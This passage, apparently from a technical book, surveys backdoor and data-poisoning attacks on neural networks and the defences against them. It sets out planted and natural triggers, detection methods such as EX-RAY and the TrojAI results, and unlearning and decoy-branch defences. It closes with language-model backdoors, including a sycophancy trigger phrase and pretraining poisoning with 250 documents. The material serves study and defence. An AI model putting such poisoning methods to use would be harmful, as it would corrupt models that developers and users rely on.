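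But most poisoned datasets differ from any innocent one. In *BadNets*, anyone who knows what a stop sign looks like can spot the poisoned examples by their false labels. This is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' conclusion that a detector needs assumptions about the data, since knowing what a stop sign looks like is one such assumption. It does limit how much their conclusion matters in practice, because the assumptions a detector needs may be well founded.

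They find four kinds of assumption in earlier defences. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network, some that triggers have a certain size or shape, and some that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. Others assume that a model can do well using only features shared by many examples, which conflicts with Feldman's argument that accuracy often depends on rare cases. Each assumption fails for some attack or dataset.

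### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of a dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on an example with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature are in the training data. The margin again measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature at $k$ is the change produced by one more example:

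$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

For instance, if a model's average margin on marked images is 2.00 after training on 100 marked images and 2.05 after training on 101, the strength at 100 is 0.05. They expect one more picture of a rare dog breed to help the model a lot with that breed, and one more picture with grass or sky in it to change very little.

They measured a trigger's strength on a dataset like the earlier example, with 500 CIFAR-10 images marked with a small red square. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The number of marked images in each half varied by chance, nearly always between 210 and 290. For each number $k$, they averaged the margin on a given image over the models trained on exactly $k$ marked images but not on that image. Models trained on more marked images gave the planted label more strongly to other marked images. The margin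 on unmarked images didn't change.

Their assumption can now be stated exactly. If $p$ training examples contain the trigger $\phi_p$, and each model trains on a share $\alpha$ of the data, then for some $\delta > 0$

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ examples. They justify it by what an attack has to achieve. Without poisoned examples the model ignores the trigger, and with all $p$ of them it obeys. The margin must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between. And if another feature in equally many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a detector would have no reason to pick out the planted one instead.

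This justification has a gap. The steep rise may not happen at $\alpha p$, where they measure it, so a very successful Trojan can look weak. This happened in one of their eight test attacks, which poisoned 5% of the data. Half the data included about 1,250 marked images, and a model trained on that many had already learned the trigger fully. One more image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained the models on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 marked images each, the measured strength recovered.

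### Searching for the strongest feature

The person looking for a Trojan doesn't know which feature to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues got around this with a method called datamodelling, which estimates how much each training image helps or hurts the model on every other image. For an image $z$, the method gives every training image a weight, and the predicted margin on $z$ is the sum of the weights of the images in the training set. The strength of a feature is then approximately

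$$s_\phi \approx \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left(\bar{w}_z^{\text{with}} - \bar{w}_z^{\text{without}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of images with the feature. The two terms in brackets are the average weights, for the image $z$, of training images with and without the feature. A strong feature is therefore one whose images help one another much more than other images help them.

The detector looks for the group of images with the highest value. There are too many possible groups to check them all, so it starts with a random group and improves it step by step, repeating this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. It then scores each image by how often it ends up in a group. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in the attack that had caused trouble, and trained a new model on the rest.

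They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with false labels and four with true ones. The clean-up raised the models' accuracy on images with the trigger from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A rival method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did better on images with the trigger in six of the eight attacks and kept more clean accuracy in all of them. But its failures were more severe. In an attack that marked 10% of the data and left the labels true, it reached only 71.3% on images with the trigger, against 84.7% for the new method.

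So the assumption held up well against these attacks, though the detector required training 100,000 small models for each one. The detector removes the strongest group it finds, whether or not somebody planted it, so it would also remove data from a clean dataset. One of the paper's own examples of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, and deleting those pictures could leave the model unable to recognise the breed.

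### Comparing a trigger with the class it imitates

Some detectors examine the trained network instead of its training data. They try to reconstruct a small pattern that makes the network give a particular answer, and raise an alarm if they find one. Natural backdoors cause false alarms in these detectors. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet network in which a 25-by-25-pixel patch made the network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looked like a junco's eyes and beak.

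EX-RAY tries to separate such triggers from planted ones by asking whether the trigger uses the same features that distinguish the two classes anyway. Let $g(x)$ be the numbers that the network computes up to some late layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the network. A mask $M$ assigns each feature in that layer a number between 0 and 1, which says how much of it to copy from one picture to the other. For a victim picture $x_v$ of class $V$ and a target picture $x_t$ of class $T$, the method finds the smallest mask for which

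$$h\big((1-M)\,g(x_v) + M\,g(x_t)\big) = T \quad\text{and}\quad h\big((1-M)\,g(x_t) + M\,g(x_v)\big) = V$$

Copying these features turns a hummingbird into a junco as far as the network is concerned, and a junco into a hummingbird. The method computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean pictures of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from victim pictures with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

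$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

Suppose the layer has five features and $M_1$ is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5). A beak patch might give an $M_2$ of (0.8, 0, 1, 0.2, 0). The two masks overlap by 1.8, which is 90% of the smaller mask's total of 2. A planted purple shape might give an $M_2$ of (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which doesn't overlap with $M_1$ at all. When the overlap is too small, EX-RAY also checks whether each mask can replace the other, and accepts the trigger as natural if both can.

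Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on networks from TrojAI, a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, in which teams competed to tell Trojaned networks from clean ones. In one test, an existing detector caught 254 of 276 Trojaned networks but wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY cut the false alarms to 19, but the detector then caught only 198 Trojaned networks. Across all their main tests, EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of false alarms and missed up to 30% more of the Trojans. Fewer false alarms may be worth the extra missed Trojans to someone who screens thousands of downloaded models, but perhaps not to someone buying a single model for a critical use.

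Other evidence suggests that planted triggers tend to behave differently from natural ones inside a network. Chen and colleagues compared CodeBERT's internal features for the same code with and without a trigger. In the last layer, planted triggers moved the features by an average distance of 7.8 and gathered the altered inputs into a separate cluster. Natural triggers moved them by only 2.8 and left them mixed up with ordinary inputs. Tao and colleagues tested a detector that blends each suspicious picture with other pictures, on the theory that a planted trigger will keep forcing the same answer. It worked reasonably well against natural patches in only three of 20 ImageNet networks. Their explanation is that natural triggers use features the network needs for its normal work, which the blended pictures also contain.

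None of this refutes Khaddaj and colleagues. EX-RAY needs some clean pictures of both classes, and it assumes that an attacker's trigger is not made of features that already separate them. The experiments show that this assumption held for most of the Trojans in these collections.

### Clean networks that detectors got wrong

The programme began in 2020 with detecting Trojans and later added removing them. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), discusses the false alarms again. The chapter on clean image models uses the term "natural vulnerability" rather than "natural Trojan", because "Trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

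For each clean model in the first 12 rounds, the final report counted how many teams' best detectors judged it correctly. In nine rounds, which included both image and text models, 4 to 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams. In the other three, the share was 1 to 3%. One of these was round 2, in which, according to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean training models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single detector can raise many false alarms that most teams' detectors don't, and the final report used a different, smaller set of 72 clean models.

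A wrong verdict doesn't prove that a model has a natural backdoor, so Reese and colleagues also looked for properties the misjudged models shared. In some rounds, these models had undergone more adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate alterations. This is awkward because, according to Liu and colleagues, the programme introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. In round 5, which used text, half of the misjudged models had trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets, a set of grocery reviews. The reviews may contain words that act as triggers, or the detectors may work poorly when a dataset is unusual. Reese and colleagues say further work is needed to tell.

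### How strong the natural triggers were

A more direct test used the road-sign classifiers of round 11. Reese and colleagues optimised patches of various sizes and positions to fool each model, clean or Trojaned. The most relevant were small patches covering 5 to 15% of the sign, which resembled the planted patch triggers. On clean models, none of these succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the programme had built its planted triggers to work almost always. Large patches did well on clean models too, but a large patch in the background can act as a second sign, which the network classifies instead of the real one.

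On Trojaned models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger by accident. For signs that had a planted trigger, 73% of the small patches on the sign with a success rate above 80% led to the same wrong answer as the attacker's pattern. Many also looked like it. When the researchers left out patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, clean and Trojaned models were about equally easy to fool.

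Plain black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs worked less well than optimised patches, and black patches and noise had no effect when placed in the background. Covering part of the sign therefore does not fully explain why the optimised patches worked.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. The summary at the front of the same report instead warns that natural Trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The measurements support a difference in degree. Planted triggers were more reliable, but the programme had selected them for reliability, and a careless attacker would produce weaker ones. Natural triggers also did better in work by Tao and colleagues, who reported 93.82%. Their networks classified ordinary photographs, and their search could choose among several target classes. In round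 11, by contrast, the patch had to work on a particular kind of sign against changing backgrounds, and many of the networks had some adversarial training.

### Military bases at eight in the morning

The patches came from a search over pixels, but an attacker could also exploit an ordinary object. Reese and colleagues imagine a program that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Soccer fields are common at schools and rare at military bases, so the program may learn to treat one as a sign of a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. The field would act as a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the training data.

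They propose a score for finding such weaknesses. Take one class $y$ and some property $Z$ that doesn't affect the class, such as the amount of cloud. The score is the change in the error rate $R_y$ for that class when the property changes from $z'$ to $z$:

$$R_y(z) - R_y(z'), \quad\text{where}\quad R_y(z) = P(\text{error} \mid \text{class } y,\ do(Z=z))$$

As in the definition of a spurious feature, $do$ means that someone sets the property by hand. Nobody can change the clouds in a million satellite pictures, so Reese and colleagues assume that the properties are independent of the class and of one another. Under that assumption, it is enough to compare the error rates in pictures that already differ. To allow for small samples, they divide the difference by its standard error:

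$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in two groups of $n$ and $n'$ pictures, and $p^*$ is the error rate in both groups together. A model's overall score is the largest value across all classes and properties.

They tried this on a network trained to recognise about 60 kinds of place in satellite pictures, which was right 67% of the time. For military facilities, the hour when the satellite took the picture had a score of −14.3. The network's error rate for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed significantly from its rate for the rest of the day.

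The score measures how sure we can be that a difference exists, not how large it is. If a network gets 20% of 400 morning pictures wrong and 40% of 1,600 others, the formula gives −7.5. With 40 and 160 pictures and the same error rates, it gives −2.4, although an attacker would gain just as much. The independence assumption is also doubtful for satellite pictures, because the hour may depend on which part of the world the satellite is passing over. Bases in one region could be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the time. The score also counts every kind of error, whereas an attacker with a Trojan can choose which wrong answer the network gives.

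### One sticker with two histories

The yellow sticker can help test what, if anything, distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural one. Suppose the town with the inventory stickers is compared with a second town, where the saboteur edited photographs of bare signs to produce the same files, and that a network trained on either set mistakes 60% of stop signs with a sticker for speed-limit signs.

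Strength can't separate the two cases, because the networks are the same. An alarm set at 80% misses both stickers, and one set at 50% catches both. In other cases strength is a useful clue, since attackers usually want reliable triggers, but the ranges overlap. Turner and colleagues rarely got above 50% with planted marks and true labels, while Tao and colleagues found natural triggers above 90%. EX-RAY would also treat the two towns alike. It may count the sticker as natural in both if it compares classes using photographs with stickers, and as planted in both if it uses photographs without them.

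The two cases differ in origin, but an inspector has to look beyond the files to tell them apart. New photographs of the signs will show stickers on most of the speed-limit signs in the first town and on none in the second. The network will also perform differently in the two towns, because the shortcut keeps working where the stickers are real. This inspection would not detect a saboteur who had put stickers on the physical signs.

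Now suppose a clerk in the first town chose yellow stickers because he knew a car company would train a network on the signs, and he wanted a way to make its cars ignore stop signs. The signs, the photographs and the network are the same as if he had only wanted to keep an inventory. His intent matters to a court, and it makes an attack more likely, but no test of the data or the network could reveal it.

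An attacker has to know a trigger to use it. If a teenager in the honest town discovers that sticky notes confuse the cars, he can exploit that accident as effectively as a Trojan of the same strength. Tao and colleagues assume the attacker has a copy of the network and a small number of inputs, which is enough to search for a natural trigger. Chen and colleagues had no copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, so they trained a small model to imitate it, searched the imitation for triggers and tried three of them on GPT-3.5. One worked 12% of the time and the other two failed.

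An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger himself, so he doesn't have to search for one, and he may never need access to the finished network. Someone who relies on a natural backdoor has to find one first and accept whatever pattern and success rate it has.

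## What bias removal and Trojan defence share

An engineer who trains a network on the stickered signs wants it to recognise stop signs, whether the stickers got there by accident or sabotage. If both affect the network through the same property of training, a remedy for one should help with the other, and she could apply it without knowing which had happened. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) proposes that each field borrow the other's methods. Methods for finding features that stay reliable across environments might protect against triggers. Methods that find triggers by their traces in a network's activations or losses might also find accidental spurious features. By then, only a few studies had approached poisoning in this way.

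### Networks learn the easy examples first

Remedies for bias and for Trojans both rely on the order in which a network learns its examples. Because of simplicity bias, the network should first fit the examples that a shortcut can solve. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning from Failure* with images of coloured digits, where each digit nearly always had its own colour. The loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first, because their colour pointed to the wrong digit, and fell only after the network had fitted the other images.

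In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the same order in poisoned data. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on the poisoned images fell much faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster still with more effective attacks and higher poisoning rates.

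This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which the network at first learned a mark on 1% of the images a tenth as fast as a core feature. The poisoning rate is part of the explanation, because at 10% the network would at first learn both equally fast. Few real classes have a single feature that every member shares and no other image has, so the network can easily learn a mark at this rate faster than it learns the core features.

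A shortcut usually solves most of the examples in ordinary biased data, but only a small minority in poisoned data. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 images and discards all those that a shortcut can solve. If an attacker has marked 1% of the images, she keeps 990. If colour gives away the digit in 99% of them, she has only 10 left to train on. A Trojan defence can therefore discard the easy examples, whereas bias removal has to keep them and give the exceptions more weight. The town's photographs are like the coloured digits, since the sticker alone gives away most of the labels.

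### A deliberately biased network

Nam and colleagues gave the exceptions more weight in training without needing colour labels. They trained two networks at the same time on the same images and used one network's mistakes to decide how much each image counted in training the other.

One network is biased on purpose. If it gives the correct label a probability $p$, its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

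where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. The slope of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy slope multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an image whose label has a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual slope, while one whose label has a probability of 0.04 keeps only 20%. The images that the network gets wrong therefore have less influence than usual, and it goes on relying on the colour it learned first.

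The other network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but multiplies the loss on each image $x$ by

$$W(x) = \frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x) + L_D(x)}$$

where $L_B$ is the cross-entropy loss of the biased network and $L_D$ that of the network being debiased. Suppose that colour matches the digit in 990 of 1,000 images. On a typical matching image, the biased network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and the other network gives it 0.7. The losses are 0.01 and 0.36, so the weight is about 0.03. On a typical exception the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.3, the losses are 3.0 and 1.2, and the weight is 0.71. The ten exceptions now have about a fifth of the total weight instead of a hundredth.

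The table gives accuracy on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Group DRO, an earlier method, requires a colour label for every training image.

| Training images with the usual colour | Ordinary training | Two networks | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

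A network trained on digits with unrelated colours scored 96.4%, so at the 99% bias level the method recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It recovered a smaller share on CIFAR-10 photographs in which each class nearly always came with one kind of image corruption, raising accuracy from 22.7% to 41.4%, compared with 80.0% for training on unbiased data.

Nam and colleagues also reversed the task and trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the correlated feature. The correlation was just as strong, but the network scored 99.97%, compared with 100% after training on unbiased data. They call such a bias benign. The digit is harder to learn than the colour, so the network did not need to use it. The losses on matching images and exceptions were almost indistinguishable, so a method that relies on that difference cannot separate the two groups.

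### Unlearning what the network learned fastest

Li and colleagues designed their defence for an engineer who controls the training but does not know which images, if any, an attacker has poisoned. Discarding every image with a low loss early in training would not be enough. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer does not help either, because by then many clean images have a low loss too.

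They therefore changed the loss for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on an image, training in this stage minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. When the loss on an image falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. This holds clean images near the threshold, while the network learns poisoned ones so quickly that they still slip below it. The engineer then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and spends the remaining 80 passes minimising

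$$\text{average loss on the rest} \;-\; \text{average loss on the isolated images}$$

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the isolated images' labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

Isolating 1% of the images is enough because the formula averages the isolated and remaining images separately, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as each remaining one. At 10% poisoning, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images. The engineer isolates at most 500 of them, so the network still learns the trigger from at least 4,500. If all 500 isolated images are poisoned, they have a total weight of 1, while the poisoned images left behind have a total weight of 4,500/49,500, or 0.09. At 70% poisoning, the images left behind have a weight of 0.70, and the defence was weaker at that rate, with two of the four attacks tested still succeeding 62% and 69%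 of the time.

The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them at a 10% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was 84.76%, compared with 83.55% for the undefended networks and 89.12% for a network trained on clean data. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the defence reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 99.38% to 7.27%.

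Later tests were less favourable. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the defence on a ResNet-18 with a partly different set of ten attacks. The attacks succeeded 28.22% of the time on average, and one succeeded 94.21% of the time. When the training data was clean CIFAR-10 images, the defence produced a network with 70.35% accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 88.41%. Zhu and colleagues point out that the method treats part of the data as poisoned even when none is. That explains some loss of accuracy, but not why the two groups' results differ so much.

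### Exchanging the remedies

Going by its formula, the two-network bias-removal method of Nam and colleagues should protect against a Trojan when trained on poisoned data if the trigger is easier to learn than the ordinary task, but should help the attacker if the trigger is harder. If the biased network learns the trigger first, its loss on the marked images is low, so the other network gives them little weight. If the biased network learns the ordinary task first, it gets the marked images wrong because they have been relabelled. A marked 7 whose label "0" has a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so the other network would give it a weight close to 1 and learn the trigger sooner.

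Unlearning has a different weakness when the labels are true. Unlearning a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with an inventory sticker pushes the network away from the rectangular plate as well as from the sticker. A poisoned stop sign doesn't cause this problem, because its label is false and making the network worse at giving that label does no harm. Attacks with true labels are the closest available test of this weakness. Li and colleagues included two, and their defence reduced the success rates to 0.09% and 0% while clean accuracy stayed above 88%. The network evidently learned the class well enough from the remaining images. The method could therefore plausibly work on some accidental shortcuts, and Li and colleagues suggest bias removal as a possible further use.

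Yang and colleagues did apply one remedy to both problems. They treat a layer as a memory in which the weights $W$ turn an incoming feature vector $k$, the key, into an output $v = Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the key that a trigger or spurious feature produces. The method changes the weights to

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

where $C$ summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and the vector $\Lambda$ is chosen so that $k^*$ now gives the output of the same image without the unwanted feature. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k^*$. A single pair of images, one with the feature and one without, can be enough for the repair.

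The same edit works for both because the network already produces the right output for the clean image, and the edit only has to make it produce that output for the altered image too. The goals differ slightly. Correcting a Trojan changes a wrong answer, but an image with a spurious feature often gets the right answer already, so the edit has to change which features the network uses to reach it. In both cases, someone must know which feature to remove from the image, while methods based on learning speed try to work without this knowledge.

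### A side branch that absorbs the trigger

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a defence that exploits how quickly networks learn triggers, without sorting the images into poisoned and clean. Before training, the engineer adds a small side branch that runs from the input straight to the network's final classifier. For a ResNet-18, the branch has three small convolutional blocks, each with a mechanism that emphasises particular regions of the image. The branch is a decoy that should learn the trigger before the main network does, and the engineer deletes it after training.

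The branch resembles the biased network of Nam and colleagues, since both are meant to learn the easy pattern. At the start of training, the error signals reaching the branch and the main network were equally strong. Within six passes, the signal from poisoned images was more than 20 times as strong in the branch as in the main network for the *BadNets* attack, and more than 1,000 times as strong for some attacks that keep the images' true labels. For clean images, the ratio stayed near 1. The defence thus uses gradient starvation, since the branch learns the trigger and so keeps the main network from learning it.

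This advantage does not last, because the main network eventually learns the trigger as well. When the researchers trained the main network and the branch together with no added penalties, five attacks still succeeded 90.79% of the time on average. They then added two penalties that push the main network and the branch towards different internal features and different predictions. Two more penalties keep the branch close to what it has already learned and the main network away from it, using the average features of each class from the previous pass. With all four penalties, the average success rate fell to 0.48%.

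The penalties could also stop the main network from learning easy but legitimate features that the branch picked up early. To prevent this, the final prediction is a weighted average in which the less certain part gets more weight:

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}} + E_{\text{branch}}}$$

Here $E$ is the entropy of a prediction, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. If the branch makes a confident prediction for an image, with an entropy of 0.1, and the main network makes an uncertain one, with an entropy of 0.9, the main network gets 90% of the weight and therefore most of the training on that image. For a poisoned image, the penalties oppose this training.

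Fixed weights worked less well than the entropy rule against *BadNets*. An equal split stopped the attack but left clean accuracy at 82.22%. Giving the main network a fixed 90% of the weight resulted in 88.71% clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded 92.28% of the time. The entropy rule resulted in 89.83% clean accuracy and a 0% attack success rate. Giving more weight to the more certain part instead also kept attack success at 0%, with 88.78% clean accuracy, so letting the weights vary seems to matter more than the direction of the rule.

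Of the ten attacks in the main test, six used false labels and four used true ones. The table shows the averages for three kinds of network. Its last row covers a single attack on a model already trained on ImageNet.

| Network and data | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ten attacks | 94.54% | 0.44% | 94.50% | 93.44% |
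| WideResNet-16-1, German traffic signs, seven attacks | 91.29% | 0.07% | 96.90% | 96.14% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet, one attack | 97.27% | 0.08% | 81.55% | 81.79% |

Three further attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded at most 1.90% of the time.

These figures are much better than those from 2021, but a low attack success rate does not mean that the network classifies marked images correctly, because the rate counts only the answer the attacker wanted. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a poisoned training image that the main network confidently assigned to a wrong class that was not the attacker's target. Similarly, if a car mistakes a stickered stop sign for a warning sign when the attacker wanted a different answer, this measure counts the attack as failed.

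The defence also depends on the trigger appearing in only a minority of the training images. Its penalties push the main network away from the branch's answers, which is harmless when those answers are the attacker's. With coloured digits, a branch that learned the colour would be right 99% of the time, and the same penalties would push the main network away from correct labels. This problem may have lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class that the attacker targeted. It was 84.4%, compared with 90.8% for a network trained on clean data. Every other class differed by less than three points.

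### Triggers treated as misleading words

Research on text had made the connection earlier. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) builds a defence on the idea that a trigger is a spurious correlation, like the word overlap between two sentences that misleads natural language inference models. It criticises Manoj and Blum's earlier work for mentioning the connection only briefly and offering no specific remedy.

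Two other defences from 2023 have a simple component learn the trigger in place of the main model. According to Zhu and colleagues, *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses the shallow layers of a language model as this component and combines them with the main model in a product of experts. This multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the shallow model favours the planted label by 99 to 1 and the main model gives every label the same probability, the product is still 99 to 1. The main model could then reduce the training error only slightly by learning the trigger.

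Tang and colleagues used shallow layers in a similar way and extended their method to images. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two defences on a pretrained image network, the attacks succeeded 8.81% and 10.81% of the time with Tang's method, and 0.01% and 0.14% with the separate branch. They think shallow layers can still pass the trigger on to the final prediction, whereas the engineer can delete a separate branch completely.

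They also explain why a method that works on text may fail on images. Attackers of language models usually poison a model that has already learned from clean data. Such a model tends to keep inputs with the trigger apart from ordinary ones, which makes the trigger easy to isolate. An image network trained from scratch learns from both kinds of input at the same time and mixes them up.

### Using triggers to measure a dataset

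In *TRAPDOOR*, Sarkar and Maniatakos (2021) instead used planted triggers to reveal a biased dataset. They call a dataset biased when one group supplies at least 55% of the samples, which is a different problem from a spurious feature. Their model is logistic regression, not a deep network. It identifies which of 11 cancers a patient has from genetic mutations, using data on 2,713 patients.

A hospital that pools its records with others on a central server can estimate what share of all the patients are men, even if it cannot see the pooled records. Sarkar and Maniatakos found that this share affects how easily a model learns a trigger. When 90% of the samples came from men, the attack success rate started higher, levelled off higher and needed fewer poisoned samples to level off than when half came from men. The hospital can therefore produce reference curves of the attack success rate from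 its own data, using known shares of men, and look for the one that best matches the curve from the server.

The model cannot output a patient's sex, so the method needs two triggers. The first makes the model use cancer labels as a code for sex, for example liver cancer for men and ovarian cancer for women. The second changes this coded answer, and its success rate gives the curve.

In tests with shares from 50% to 80%, for both sex and race, the method flagged every dataset at 55% or above and neither dataset at 50%. Its estimates of the share were less accurate. For sex, three were exact and the others were off by 5 to 10 percentage points, and for race the error reached 15. Only 5 points separate a balanced dataset from a biased one by this definition, so a larger test might reveal detection errors. The hospital also needs enough data of the same kind as the pool, and a server that will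 train on its triggers. The experiment shows that the success of planting depends on the make-up of the data, but it does not test whether a Trojan defence can remove a bias.

### When the trigger is hard to learn, or the task is easy

The methods based on learning speed fail if the trigger is not among the easiest patterns in the data. Li and colleagues had more trouble with triggers that blend into the background, and suspected that clean images contain similar patterns. Zhu and colleagues' side branch had to be the right size to stop the two attacks with the most complex triggers. With the standard branch, these attacks succeeded 1.33% and 1.06% of the time. With a smaller branch, both succeeded more than 80% of the time, and with a larger one, they succeeded 80.41% and 65.16% of the time. The small branch could not learn these triggers reliably. The large one learned them, but its predictions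 became so confident that the entropy rule passed the poisoned images on to the main network. The right size therefore can't be chosen in advance without knowing the attack.

Li and colleagues argue that a strong attack needs an easy trigger, because a hard one works less often or requires more poisoned images. This is reasonable for an attacker who can add only a few images, but someone who publishes a whole dataset can compensate for a harder trigger with a higher poisoning rate.

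Like the detectors that Khaddaj and colleagues discussed, these methods rest on an assumption, in this case that the network learns the unwanted pattern fastest. This assumption also fails when a core feature is at least as easy to learn as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Zhu and colleagues found that their branch learned some legitimate features along with the trigger, and clean accuracy fell.

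Both the unlearning method and the side branch also require control over training. The TrojAI programme concentrated on defenders who download a finished model and have to find and remove the Trojan in its weights. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because nobody can reliably remove a Trojan without damaging the model's normal performance. The programme's methods could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that the repaired model was clean.

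## Planted patterns in language models

A Trojan in a road-sign classifier can only make it choose the wrong sign from a short list. A language model writes text, and an agent, which is a language model connected to other software, can also run commands on a computer. An attacker can therefore plant a behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, instead of a false label.

Language models do still learn from labels. They read a document one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and training raises the probability they give to the token that comes next:

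$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with the next token $x_t$ as the label. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, most of the documents come from the web. Whoever writes a document also writes its labels, unlike an outsider who contributes photographs for others to label. Developers then fine-tune the model, which is also called post-training, on smaller sets of prompts and responses that they usually choose more carefully.

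*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger" comes before the question, and the response agrees with the user. After training, if a user suggests Quito, the model answers Lima unless the phrase comes before the question. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate close to 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%. The wrong answer differs from question to question, so the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the prompt, like the *BadNets* network that read each marked digit as the next one.

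The trigger can also be a topic, such as a comparison between two car makers, or a situation, such as working on a certain company's computers. A planted behaviour is harder to measure than a planted label, because many different texts count as flattery or bad advice. Researchers usually have another program judge each response, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate.

### 250 poisoned documents

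According to the earlier calculation in bits, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reported the largest experiments on pretraining poisoning up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for matching the amount of text to the size of the model, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

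The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. Researchers can measure gibberish during pretraining, whereas a behaviour such as obeying harmful requests often shows only after fine-tuning. They measured it using perplexity, which is 10 if a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and rises as the text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 means the text has visibly deteriorated.

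With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, whatever their size, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

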